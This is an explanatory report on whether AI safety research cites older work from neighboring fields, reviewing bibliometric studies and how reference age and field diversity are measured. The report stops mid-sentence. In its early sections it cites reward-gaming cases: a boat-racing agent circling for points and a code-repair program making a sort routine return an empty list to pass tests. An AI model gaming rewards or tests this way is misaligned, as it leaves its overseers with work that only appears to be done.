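# Whether AI Safety Papers Now Cite Older Research from Neighboring Fields: The Evidence and Its Limits

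## The charge of uncited prior work and how it becomes a measurable question

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from behaving in harmful or unintended ways. Their problems include specifying a goal that a system cannot satisfy in a way nobody intended, and keeping a system reliable in conditions that its training data did not cover. Economists, engineers and statisticians worked on closely related problems decades before the field had a name. Critics say that AI safety researchers reinvent this earlier work under new vocabulary and do not cite it. If the critics are right, these researchers spend effort on solved problems and overlook methods that would work better than their own.

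The best documented version of the charge comes from natural language processing. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe trace two groups that both study the inner workings of language models. One began within natural language processing around 2016. The other, which calls its work mechanistic interpretability, began in computer vision, drew many recruits from the AI safety community and turned to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect public complaints from the older group that the newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. According to one complaint, a paper ignored about five years of directly relevant work, including improved baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older group's literature, and most of the complaints are social media posts, so the evidence comes from an interested party and doesn't measure how often prior work goes uncited.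 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a news article about the field's distance from universities, repeats the complaint with the same quoted words, so it adds little independent evidence.

The article's explanation is that researchers who expect very capable AI within a few years think three months is too long to wait for a conference, so they post on preprint servers or on the forum LessWrong, where no outside reviewer has to approve the text. In *AI safety*, a statistical study of the field's publications, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) had already warned that ideas which stay in blogs and comment threads make "reinventing more likely". This is good reason to suspect that prior work is neglected, but it doesn't measure how much.

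### An older idea from each neighboring field

An *AI safety paper* is one whose stated aim is to prevent harmful or unintended behavior of AI systems, though the exact definition varies by study. The *neighboring fields* are economics, control theory, statistics and evolutionary computation, each of which had its own version of a problem that now appears in AI safety papers.

If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, and the tests measure basic skills well but curiosity badly, teachers will shift their attention to basic skills. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem. An agent divides effort among several tasks, the employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus on each signal. In the main case, the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so a bigger bonus on one task draws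 effort away from the others. The case for a bonus on any task therefore weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. The best contract can even be a flat wage when one of the tasks can be measured well. An AI developer faces a similar problem when a reward function (the score that a system learns to maximize) captures only the measurable part of a goal.

Control theory deals with feedback and constraints. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the system to plan several moves ahead within fixed limits, carries out the first move, then plans again. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) describes online reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards while it acts, as an AI counterpart to feedback control. It also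 points to safety filters for AI systems that already rely on model predictive control. But it cautions that control methods work from a mathematically explicit description of the system, so they don't transfer directly to AI in general.

Statisticians have long studied what happens when training data and test data differ. In the case that they call covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and output stays the same. A medical classifier might learn from young patients and then serve old ones, for example. By 2000 the literature contained a standard correction, which multiplies the weight of each training example by

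$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

so that examples typical of the test data count for more. The literature also contained a less obvious result. The shift distorts what a model learns only if the model is too simple to express the true relation; otherwise ordinary maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, still converges on the right answer as data accumulate. AI safety papers usually call the wider problem distributional shift, and Juric and colleagues list it among the field's topics.

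Evolutionary computation breeds programs or designs by keeping those that score best on a fitness function and varying them. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for ground speed, hoping for legs or a snake-like crawl. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, since falling is fast. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story and 31 others. In one, a program that repairs faulty code had to fix a sorting routine. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the program made the routine always return an empty list. Most of these stories had circulated by word of mouth before 2018, so an AI safety author who wrote about the same behavior in 2016 might have had nothing to cite.

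### Four questions in one complaint

The complaint that AI safety researchers ignore older work runs together four questions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Do their papers cite older work from neighboring fields at all?
- Do they use what they cite?
- Is the level too low?
- Has the level risen?

A paper's bibliography can show whether it cites older work, but not whether it uses that work. A *reference* is an item in a paper's own bibliography, not a citation that the paper receives from others. *Engagement* means that a paper uses a result, method or argument from the cited work, rather than only mentioning it.

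*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is an example of engagement with older research in economics and law. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield begin with a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points, and the system circled around the targets without ever finishing the race. They then pair the reasons economists and legal scholars give for why contracts never cover every contingency with reasons why reward functions go wrong. For instance, a contract leaves out terms that no court could verify, and a reward function leaves out behavior that no known technique can teach. They conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan around them. They also note that the parallel weakens because a human agent already has their own interests, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer.

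*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) names Ashby's law of requisite variety, Simon's bounded rationality and Perrow's theory of normal accidents, all decades old, in one sentence of its related-literature section, and in the next calls its new framework closest in spirit to this tradition. A bibliography count would show that the preprint cites several older works. The passage shows that its author knows them, but only a reading of the whole text can establish whether the argument depends on any of them.

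#### "Too low" needs a standard of relevance

No paper can cite everything that resembles it, so a low number of citations to older work proves nothing until someone specifies which works the paper should have cited. A *missed citation* is a relevant work that a reviewer or reader says the paper should have cited, and disputes are nearly always about what counts as relevant. A shared topic is a weak test, because it would make the whole economics of incentives relevant to every paper about reward functions. A stricter test is whether the older work would have changed the paper's method or conclusion.

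Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, applies something close to the stricter test. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and evaluation metrics score them afterwards. Gehrmann argues that two research communities have built much the same tool while barely reading each other's work. To test the rebuttal that they may have little to learn from each other, he tried CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a benchmark for reward models. The benchmark includes a set of hard translation comparisons, for which its creators had called for more sophisticated methods without trying any existing translation metric. From English to Chinese, CometKiwi scored 86, against 80 for GPT-4o. From English to German, it scored 68, against 69 for the best large model. Into English it did badly, scoring 59 from both languages, where GPT-4o scored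 71 and 77. These results show that the benchmark should have included the older metric as a baseline, but they fall well short of showing that the older field had solved the problem. A critic who claims that AI safety papers' citation rate for economics or control theory is "too low" would need evidence of this sort for each omission.

#### "Risen" needs a comparison over time

Measuring change requires repeating the count for several years, with the same rules for what counts as an AI safety paper or a neighboring field. The comparison should also use shares of references rather than totals, since bibliographies can get longer.

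Even a real rise in the share could be a *composition effect*, a change in an average that comes from a change in who writes the papers, with no author behaving differently. Interpretability is a likely example. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that researchers from the older language-processing group increasingly call their own work mechanistic interpretability, partly because the label attracts students and funders. Those researchers presumably cite the older literature as they always did, so papers under the label would cite it more even if no newcomer had read any of it. This may be good enough for a reader who wants a better-informed literature, but it would not show that the critics had persuaded anyone.

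### Why 2015, and what is wrong with it

*Older work* means work published before 2015, unless a study uses another cutoff. The date is convenient because most earlier work predates a sizable AI safety field. Juric and colleagues found that publication on AI safety grew quickly from about 2015.

The 2015 cutoff is also arbitrary. In the same data, papers on AI ethics took off around 2010 and papers on AI policy only in 2018, so a different choice of topics would suggest a different year. Some of the work that critics say is neglected was also published after the cutoff. The language-processing studies that Saphra and Wiegreffe defend date mostly from 2016 to 2020, so a count of pre-2015 references would miss most of them. Such a count can also miss older research that is cited through a recent paper. A reference to Lehman and colleagues counts as recent, although it may be there for a 1994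 experiment in which simulated creatures fell over.

A fixed cutoff year also makes trends harder to measure. A 2016 paper citing a 2013 study and a 2026 paper citing a 2023 study both cite work that was three years old, but only the 2016 paper counts as citing "older work". The measured share will therefore tend to fall over time even if citation habits don't change. *Reference age*, the citing paper's publication year minus the cited work's, avoids this problem because it is measured from the citing paper's date. But neither measure is reliable alone, because the average reference age can fall while authors keep citing the same classics, as a growing field gives them more recent work to cite.

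### What each kind of evidence can observe

Reference counts can cover many papers but give little detail about each. For his *corpus*, the set of papers a study counts, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers a year from 2021 to 2025 from each of two communities, one working on reward models and the other on evaluation metrics. He assigned the works they cited to a field by looking for words such as "metric" or "reward" in titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10% of cited works came from the other community, with no clear change over the years. The works cited in 2025 were 3.6 years old on average for reward-model papers and 5.0 years for evaluation-metric papers. Gehrmann warns that the exact figures depend on his keywords, and he counts a paper as "older" after three years, whereas the relevant work in economics or control theory is decades old. His method would still suit the question about AI safety,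 but no published study appears to have sorted the references in AI safety papers by both field and age. Any conclusion about AI safety drawn from reference counts for machine learning in general is therefore an inference.

Literature reviews show which topics a field covers and which works its members consider central, but their corpora are hard to compare because they define AI safety differently. Juric and colleagues include ethics, fairness and privacy in AI safety, whereas Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat safety and ethics as two largely parallel tracks. Keyword searches also work poorly on parts of the field. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) selects its studies by hand, giving priority to influential ones, because the literature on its subject has no stable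 index terms. This selection suits an appraisal of the evidence, but influential papers may cite prior work quite differently from the rest.

Close reading is the only way to observe a paper's engagement with earlier research directly. It can also reveal a specific gap. Gehrmann, for example, notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, cites no earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation. However, critics tend to pick papers that annoyed them, so their examples may not be representative.

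Reviewer comments record missed citations while the authors can still add them. But a reviewer has to know the older field to notice that it is missing, and one from the same circle as the authors may well not know it either, so a review that mentions no missing citations is weak evidence that nothing was left out.

Showing why citation habits changed takes more evidence than showing that they changed. One proposed cause is the *bridging survey*, a paper that explains an older field's results to AI safety readers, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do in part for the economics of contracts. Another is review at specialist workshops. If references to economics rose after such a survey appeared, the survey might have caused the rise, or economists might have started writing AI safety papers in the same years. Telling these apart requires checking who cited the survey and what they had cited before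 reading it.

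## How old machine learning references are, and which fields they come from

Many AI safety papers are also machine learning papers. If machine learning papers in general cite mostly recent computer science, an AI safety paper that does the same doesn't show a problem specific to AI safety. A critic would have to show that AI safety papers do worse than comparable machine learning papers. Several large counts of references, most of which cover natural language processing (NLP) papers, provide a baseline for that comparison. Most of their data end between 2021 and 2023, so they describe the recent past better than the present.

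### Measuring age and field

Suppose a paper $x$ has $M$ references, with reference ages $a_1, \dots, a_M$. The *mean reference age* is

$$\bar{a}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i$$

and the *share of references at least $k$ years old* is

$$S_k(x) = \frac{\text{number of references with } a_i \ge k}{M}$$

Researchers usually set $k$ to 10. To get a figure for a whole year, they average over all the papers of that year.

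For fields, a common measure is the *field-diversity index*

$$D = 1 - \sum_f q_f^2$$

where $q_f$ is the share of references that belong to field $f$. $D$ is the chance that two references, drawn at random with replacement, come from different fields. It is 0 when every reference belongs to one field, and it can't exceed $1 - 1/F$ when there are $F$ fields.

Here is an invented bibliography of ten items from a paper published in 2026:

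| Published | Age | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (three works) | 1 | Computer science |
| 2024 (two works) | 2 | Computer science |
| 2023 | 3 | Computer science |
| 2022 | 4 | Statistics |
| 2019 | 7 | Computer science |
| 2011 | 15 | Statistics |
| 1991 | 35 | Economics |

The ages add up to 71, so the mean is 7.1 years. Two of the ten works are at least ten years old, so $S_{10}$ is 20%. Seven references are to computer science, two to statistics and one to economics, which gives

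$$D = 1 - (0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.46$$

Without the 1991 economics paper, the mean drops to 4.0 years, $S_{10}$ to 11% and $D$ to 0.35. That one reference accounted for almost half of the mean age. Some studies also report medians for this reason, and here the median is 2.5 years with the 1991 paper and 2 years without it.

$D$ also doesn't depend on which fields are cited. Replacing the economics paper with one on geology would leave $D$ at 0.46. The share of references that go to each neighboring field is more useful for assessing the critics' charge.

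### Reference ages rose until about 2014, then fell

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the references of about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP conference papers. The mean reference age was 6.0 years. About 62% of the cited works came from the five years before the citing paper, and about 17% were more than ten years old.

The share of references in NLP papers that were at least ten years old rose, with one interruption, to about 30% in 2014, then fell to 17.5% by 2021, the lowest on record. Older references had also become more common in computer science as a whole. Singh and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Verstak and colleagues, which found that 28% of the references in computer science papers from 2013 were to works more than ten years old, up by 39% since 1990. Verstak and colleagues attributed this rise to online access,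 which had made old papers easier to find. Singh and colleagues attribute the later fall in NLP to the arrival of deep learning and transformers (the network design behind current language models) and to the large number of new papers.

Bibliographies also got longer over the same years. The average NLP paper had about 42% more references in 2021 than in 2014. If a 2014 paper had 20 references, about 6 would have been at least ten years old. A comparable 2021 paper would have had about 28, of which about 5 were that old. So the share of older references fell by about 42%, but the number per paper fell by only about 17%. The share fell mostly because papers cited more recent works, and less because they cited fewer old ones.

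Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, asked whether this was peculiar to NLP. They took about 300,000 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022, in 15 subject categories, and looked up the references in the database Semantic Scholar. All four AI categories moved the same way, while several others did not. Some of their mean reference ages, in years, were:

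| Category | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Statistical methodology | 13.3 | 14.7 |

The mean age of references, averaged over the four AI categories, fell from above 12 years to below 7. One odd value inflates this drop. The mean for the artificial intelligence category was 17.6 years in 2013 and 12.2 a year later, a fall too sudden to reflect a change of habits. Without that category, the average still fell substantially, from 10.5 years to 6.6, or by 37% instead of 45%.

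Two other parts of Nguyen and Eger's data need care. They report that only 3.4% of NLP references in 2022 were at least ten years old, far below the 17.5% that Singh and colleagues found for 2021. The 3.4% also doesn't fit their own mean reference age of 6.2 years. If the younger references averaged four years, the older ones would have to average nearly 70. Their values for general economics, which would matter most here, are identical to those for statistical finance in 2020, 2021 and 2022, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The statistics category looks sound, and in 2022 its papers cited work about twice as old as machine learning papers did.

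*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) makes the widest comparison. It sampled about 1% of the papers published from 1980 to 2023 in each of 20 fields, using OpenAlex, an open database of about 240 million papers. It also drew separate samples for NLP and machine learning. Over the whole period, the mean reference age was lowest in NLP, at 9.4 years. It was 9.6 years in machine learning, 10.4 in economics, 11.5 in mathematics and 14.9 in history.

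Wahle and colleagues report a drop of 12.8% from the peak for NLP and 5.5% for machine learning. They apply the 12.8% figure to the mean age of references in one place and to the share of references more than ten years old in another, so it is unclear which fell by that amount. Across all 20 fields, the share of older references peaked in 2019 and has since fallen by 2.2%.

NLP references are on average 6.0 years old in the ACL Anthology and 9.4 years old in OpenAlex, partly because the studies cover different periods and partly because the databases define NLP differently. A comparison of AI safety with machine learning therefore has to use the same database and the same years for both.

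### Neglect or faster publication

Singh and colleagues use the term *citational amnesia* for the failure to cite enough relevant good work from the past. They concede that nobody can measure it directly, since deciding what counts as "enough", "relevant" and "good" takes expert judgment. They treat the falling age of references as a reason for the field to reflect on its habits. Nguyen and Eger think the trend doesn't justify even that. They argue that in a fast-growing field, new results arrive sooner and old ones go out of date sooner, so citing newer work is a natural response.

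Some simple mathematics shows how much growth alone could do. Suppose the relevant literature grows at a continuous rate $g$ per year. Suppose also that an author's chance of citing any particular paper falls at a rate $\lambda$ for each year of its age. The number of references of age $a$ is then proportional to $e^{-ga}$ (there are fewer old papers to cite) times $e^{-\lambda a}$ (authors prefer recent ones). The mean reference age is

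$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{\lambda + g}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no growth, the mean reference age is 10 years. If the literature grows at 7% a year, the mean falls to 5.9 years, even though authors are just as willing to cite old papers. The mean depends only on the sum of $\lambda$ and $g$, so we can't tell from a fall in reference age alone whether authors are neglecting older work or the literature is growing faster.

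NLP grew fast enough to affect the age of its references. Nguyen and Eger note that submissions to the field's main conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, or about 20% a year. If a literature grew at that rate for long enough, authors who picked papers at random would have a mean reference age of about 5.5 years. The observed figure for NLP in 2022 was 6.2. This doesn't prove that growth caused the whole fall, because submissions aren't publications and nine years of fast growth is too short for the 5.5-year estimate to hold exactly. But in a field growing this fast, a mean age of six years is not a sign that authors neglect older work.

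The same formula implies that the mean age of references stays constant once a field has grown at a steady rate for long enough. The data partly fit this. In the AI categories, mean ages barely changed between 2020 and 2022, and Nguyen and Eger suggest that they may not fall much further.

Wahle and colleagues reject the growth explanation, and their main evidence is a volume-adjusted age. It divides mean reference age by the logarithm of $V$, the number of papers that the field published that year:

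$$\text{adjusted age} = \frac{\bar{a}}{\log(V + 1)}$$

For NLP, the adjusted age fell by 10.4%, not much less than the unadjusted 12.8%. The paper concludes that growth in volume does not directly drive the trend.

The formula can't support that conclusion, because growth in a field lowers the adjusted age even when the mean reference age doesn't change. If a field grew from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year while its mean reference age stayed at ten years, the logarithm would rise by a third and the adjusted age would fall by a quarter. Growth should therefore make the adjusted fall larger than the unadjusted one, but the reported adjusted fall is smaller. Either the number of NLP papers in the data fell after the peak, or the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

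Their correlations are better evidence. In NLP, the correlation between the yearly number of papers and the mean reference age was 0.65 between 2000 and 2010, and −0.47 between 2010 and 2020. In machine learning, it also reversed, from 0.75 to −0.50. If growth alone determined the age of references, more papers should have meant younger references in both decades. Something else must have raised the age in the earlier decade, plausibly easier online access. Growth may have caused the later fall, but it doesn't explain the whole trend.

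The two teams also disagree about slower-growing fields. Wahle and colleagues found that the share of older references in mathematics has fallen by 2.8% since 2017. Nguyen and Eger studied only one mathematics category, the analysis of partial differential equations, and found that the mean age of references rose from 15.7 years in 2017 to 17.2 in 2022. A single specialty may well differ from mathematics as a whole. If the share of older references is also falling in established fields that aren't growing quickly, growth is a less convincing explanation for the decline.

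Neither team reports a better control, which would compare references with the number of papers available to cite. For each earlier year, a researcher would count the relevant papers and work out what fraction of them later authors cited. If that fraction held steady for ten-year-old papers while their share of bibliographies fell, growth in the number of papers would explain the decline. If the fraction also fell, authors would have become less willing to cite old work.

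Authors may be right to cite old papers less. Nguyen and Eger give the example of automatic metrics for judging generated text, where metrics from the early 2000s dominated for a long time until much better ones replaced them within a few years. A paper that cites only the newer metrics misses little. But fast progress doesn't fully excuse gaps in citation. According to Gehrmann, researchers on reward models overlook work that includes these newer metrics, most of which were only a few years old at the time. Authors can therefore overlook a neighboring field even when their references aren't too recent, and measuring the age of those references wouldn't reveal it.

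Growth is probably responsible for much of the fall in reference ages, so the fall can't show on its own that machine learning researchers neglect older work. How they use the old works they do cite gives a weaker reason for concern. Semantic Scholar labels some references as highly influential, based mainly on how often the citing paper mentions them and the wording around each mention. In Nguyen and Eger's data, these were on average 0.8 years younger than references overall. Researchers seem to rely slightly more on their newer references, which fits the suspicion that some older ones are only passing mentions. But the gap is small, and an algorithm assigned the labels.

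### Four out of five NLP references go to computer science

AI researchers used to draw on a wider range of fields. In *The Evolution of Citation Graphs in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019), Frank, Wang and colleagues traced the references of AI papers back to the 1950s. Early AI researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science.

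The most detailed figures are for NLP. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic classifier to sort the works cited in about 77,000 NLP papers, which contained 3.1 million references, into 23 fields. Computer science received 81.8% of the references, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

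NLP papers also came to cite one another more. About 5% of their references were to other NLP papers in 1980, and 40% were in 2020. By 2022, NLP's share matched the average of the 23 fields. That comparison makes NLP look somewhat less insular than it is, because the other fields are whole disciplines with far more of their own papers to cite. Still, much of the increase is what one would expect when a small specialty grows into a large one.

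The same study introduced the field-diversity index for this purpose, but its index values are hard to use. According to the abstract, diversity fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the body of the paper, however, 0.31 is the index for the citations that NLP papers *receive*, while the index for their own references fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020. The paper also gives an overall index of 0.57 for references, which doesn't match its percentages, because if 81.8% of references go to one field, $D$ can't exceed $1 - 0.818^2 = 0.33$, however the rest are divided. The percentages are safer to use, and they show the same decline.

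These categories are also too broad for the question about AI safety. Semantic Scholar's 23 fields include economics, but not statistics or control theory, whose papers would mostly fall under mathematics or engineering. Evolutionary computation belongs to computer science, so references to its classics would not count as citations to another field. Between 2000 and 2020, linguistics fell from 60% to 27% of the references that NLP papers made outside computer science, and mathematics gained much of that share. Wahle and colleagues attribute this to the mathematics of deep learning. Some of the increase could have been in statistics, but their categories can't show how much.

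Outside NLP, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Its data end in 2022 and exclude NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which the study's database did not cover. Eight of the ten fields that these papers cited most belong to computer science. Those ten fields received 77% of the references in industry-funded papers and 72% in papers with no declared funding.

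Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers cite slightly younger references. Between 2018 and 2022 the mean reference age was 4.8 years for industry-funded papers and 5.0 for unfunded ones. In their 2024 study, Wahle and colleagues had found a much wider gap between employers. Mean reference ages were five to seven years for papers from a handful of companies, such as Google and IBM, and up to about twelve for papers from universities. But universities publish on every subject, while companies publish mostly on technical ones, and the small gap at AI conferences suggests that most of the difference comes from subject matter. Companies publish a good deal of AI safety research, so a change in the mix of companies and universities could shift the field's mean reference age even if neither group changed how it cites.

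### Older references tend to come from outside

A 2024 study by Wahle and colleagues broke down the age of references in NLP papers by the field of the cited work. The computer science works that NLP papers cite are mostly four to ten years old. Cited works from other fields are more often ten to twenty years old, and those from mathematics and linguistics average about 13 years. Nobody appears to have done the same analysis for AI safety papers.

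Papers that cite fewer outside fields will therefore tend to have newer references, even if the mix of old and new computer science they cite has not changed. In the same study, the spread of reference ages correlated with the spread of fields cited at 0.44 in NLP and 0.39 in machine learning.

Citing other fields does not always mean citing older work, however. When NLP papers cite engineering, the cited works are only 4.1 years old on average. Control theory is partly an engineering subject, so an AI safety paper could cite plenty of it without citing anything from before 2015. Such a paper would score well if citations were counted only by field, even though it might omit the classic results that critics have in mind.

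The most relevant figures for the years after 2023 come from papers on reward models, which are central to much alignment work. Gehrmann found that the share of references more than three years old in these papers fell sharply every year between 2021 and 2025. He calls them an outlier, and papers on evaluation metrics showed no such trend.

This decline alone doesn't show neglect, though it looks bad for a topic so close to AI safety. The growth argument applies especially strongly here because reward models of the current kind became popular only within those five years, so the literature on them is very young. The more troubling result is still that these papers rarely cite work on evaluation metrics. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that language models tend to cite older work than human authors do, so AI writing tools will make any trend in the newest papers harder to interpret.

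### Why a fixed cutoff makes references look newer every year

We can easily calculate how much the fixed 2015 cutoff distorts a trend if reference ages follow an exponential distribution, where the number of references falls by the same percentage with each additional year of age.

Singh and colleagues' data support the assumption that reference ages follow an exponential distribution reasonably well. They found that after an early peak, citations to a paper fall by half about every four years. An exponential distribution with a half-life of four years has a mean of $4/\ln 2 = 5.8$ years, with 18% of references more than ten years old. They measured a mean of 6.0 years, with about 17% of references that old. In some fields the distribution has a longer tail. For machine learning papers in 2022, Nguyen and Eger report a mean reference age of 7.6 years and a median of 4, whereas an exponential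 distribution with that mean would have a median of 5.3.

If the mean reference age is $\mu$, a paper published in year $t$ has a share of references from before year $c$ equal to

$$P(t) = e^{-(t-c)/\mu}$$

Let $\mu$ be 7 years, which is close to the recent figures for machine learning, and let the cutoff $c$ be 2015. In 2018 the cutoff is three years back, so the share of references older than the cutoff is $e^{-3/7}$, or 65%. In 2026 it is eleven years back, and the share is $e^{-11/7}$, or 21%. The share falls by about two-thirds even though citation habits haven't changed. The exact numbers depend on the exponential form, but the share would fall under other forms too.

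A moving window avoids this problem by counting references that are at least $k$ years old when the citing paper appears. Under the same assumptions, the share of references at least ten years old is $e^{-10/7}$, or 24%, in every year. The table below compares the two measures in two scenarios. In the first, citation habits stay the same. In the second, authors start to cite older work, and the mean reference age rises evenly from 7 years in 2018 to 10 years in 2026.

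| Year of citing paper | Before 2015, habits unchanged | At least 10 years old, habits unchanged | Before 2015, mean age rising | At least 10 years old, mean age rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 65% | 24% | 65% | 24% |
| 2020 | 49% | 24% | 52% | 28% |
| 2022 | 37% | 24% | 44% | 31% |
| 2024 | 28% | 24% | 38% | 34% |
| 2026 | 21% | 24% | 33% | 37% |

With the cutoff fixed at 2015, a real improvement appears as a drop in the share of older references from 65% to 33%. To keep that share at 65% until 2026, authors would have to raise the mean age of their references from 7 years to almost 26. A critic who used this measure would conclude that AI safety researchers were neglecting older research even if they had responded to criticism by citing more of it.

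With a moving window, more references to AI safety's own early work will count as old each year. In 2026 a ten-year window counts everything up to 2016 as old, and by then AI safety researchers were already publishing a growing number of papers. The share of old references could therefore rise without a single additional reference to economics or statistics. The measure that fits the critics' charge is the share of references that are both at least ten years old and from a neighboring field. In the ten-item bibliography above, that share is 20%, made up of the 2011 statistics paper and the 1991 economics paper.

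The window also doesn't correct for growth in the literature. If the AI safety literature expands quickly, this share will tend to fall for the reasons Nguyen and Eger give. The fairest test therefore compares it with the same share in machine learning papers from the same years, on topics growing about as fast.

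## What reviews and maps of the AI safety literature have counted

To find out whether AI safety papers now cite older research from neighboring fields, someone would have to sort their references by both field and age. A handful of searches of arXiv and the web turned up no study that does this, although one may exist. Since 2020 researchers have counted other things: AI safety papers, the terms in their abstracts, their co-authors and the citations they receive. Each count is somewhat relevant to how close AI safety is to older fields, but none measures whether its papers cite older work.

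### The closest existing designs

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses OpenAlex to compare five subfields of AI over time. It tracks how many papers and authors each subfield has, how often the papers are cited and which countries the authors are based in. A similar comparison could answer most of this report's question if it recorded the field and age of every work that AI safety papers cite.

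The study's data also have two problems. The number of papers in one subfield drops in 2012 because the relevant conferences didn't take place that year. Papers published after 2020 also seem to receive few citations, probably because later authors have had little time to cite them. This delay doesn't affect a paper's own references, which are complete when it is published, so a study of references could include papers from last month.

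Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), collected some of the data needed to check whether safety papers cite older research from neighboring fields. They gathered 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the 1,679 other arXiv papers that those papers cite, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for the field. But they used the cited papers only to train a program to tell alignment research from other AI research, and didn't sort them by field or age.

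Sorting the 1,679 cited papers would have settled little anyway. ArXiv opened in 1991, so the collection leaves out nearly all older work, along with books and most journal articles in economics and engineering. It also has only 2.4 cited papers for each alignment paper. That figure is low partly because some works appear in many bibliographies, but most of the references are probably missing.

A smaller project shows how researchers could code papers by hand. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) registered a plan to code at least 30 alignment papers for five yes-or-no features, with two people coding each paper. None of the features concerns older literature, but one is whether the paper cites an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie coded ten papers alone in a pilot and found that none cited any of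 these.

The pilot also shows how little a small sample can establish. If none of $n$ papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

If none of ten sampled papers has a feature, up to 27.8% of all papers could still have it. With thirty papers, the limit is 11%. Suppose a sixth feature recorded whether a paper uses a result at least ten years old from economics, control theory, statistics or evolutionary computation. Finding no examples in thirty papers would show that such use is uncommon, but up to one paper in nine could still contain it.

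### Citation clusters and citations received

Researchers have used citation data to study AI safety for several years, though for other purposes. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a map of science built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The map groups papers into clusters by the citation links between them. Toner and Acharya searched it for safety keywords, then read titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant clusters. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what its goal should be).

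Toner and Acharya then listed the most-cited works in each area. The top two in robustness were from 2014 and 2015, and the top work in interpretability was from 2014. The top three in reward learning were older, from 2009, 2004 and 2000, which Toner and Acharya connect with a steadier flow of papers in the early 2010s. But all three came from robotics and machine learning, so they aren't examples of researchers turning to a neighboring field.

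These lists include only works inside the eight clusters, so an economics classic could hardly have appeared on them. Economists cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper on incentives far more often than AI researchers do, so it would belong to an economics cluster even if every paper on reward learning cited it. The critics' charge concerns links between clusters. CSET's data should contain those links, and someone could count how many run from the eight safety clusters to clusters in economics or control theory. Toner and Acharya instead set out to find where AI safety research was growing and in which countries.

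Several other studies count the citations that AI safety papers receive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the 1,272 company papers, 255 (20%) were about safety and reliability, as were 438 of the 3,140 university papers (14%). The study also adds up the citations to each research area. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) covers papers in the Scopus database from 1995 to June 2025 and combines citation metrics with maps of co-authors and keywords.

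The number of citations a paper receives can show how useful or well known it was among later authors, but not what earlier research it drew on. A paper that reinvents an old economic result may attract many citations if its readers don't know the original either.

### Shared vocabulary

In one of the first quantitative studies of the field, Juric and colleagues (2020) reported growth in publications since about 2015. They also reported that most of the field's technical issues remained open because it was so new. Critics would answer that some of these issues look open only because the older solutions have different names. A count of papers on "AI safety" can't settle that dispute, because it leaves out the older papers needed for the comparison.

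Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make the best quantitative case that AI safety continues older engineering traditions. On November 1, 2023, they searched the scholarly databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined an AI term with a word starting with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the citation search, excluding those that weren't mainly about AI, didn't present safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow use.

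They next examined which terms occur together. A program took the terms that appear in at least ten titles or abstracts, and linked any two that appear in the same one. The resulting network had four clusters:

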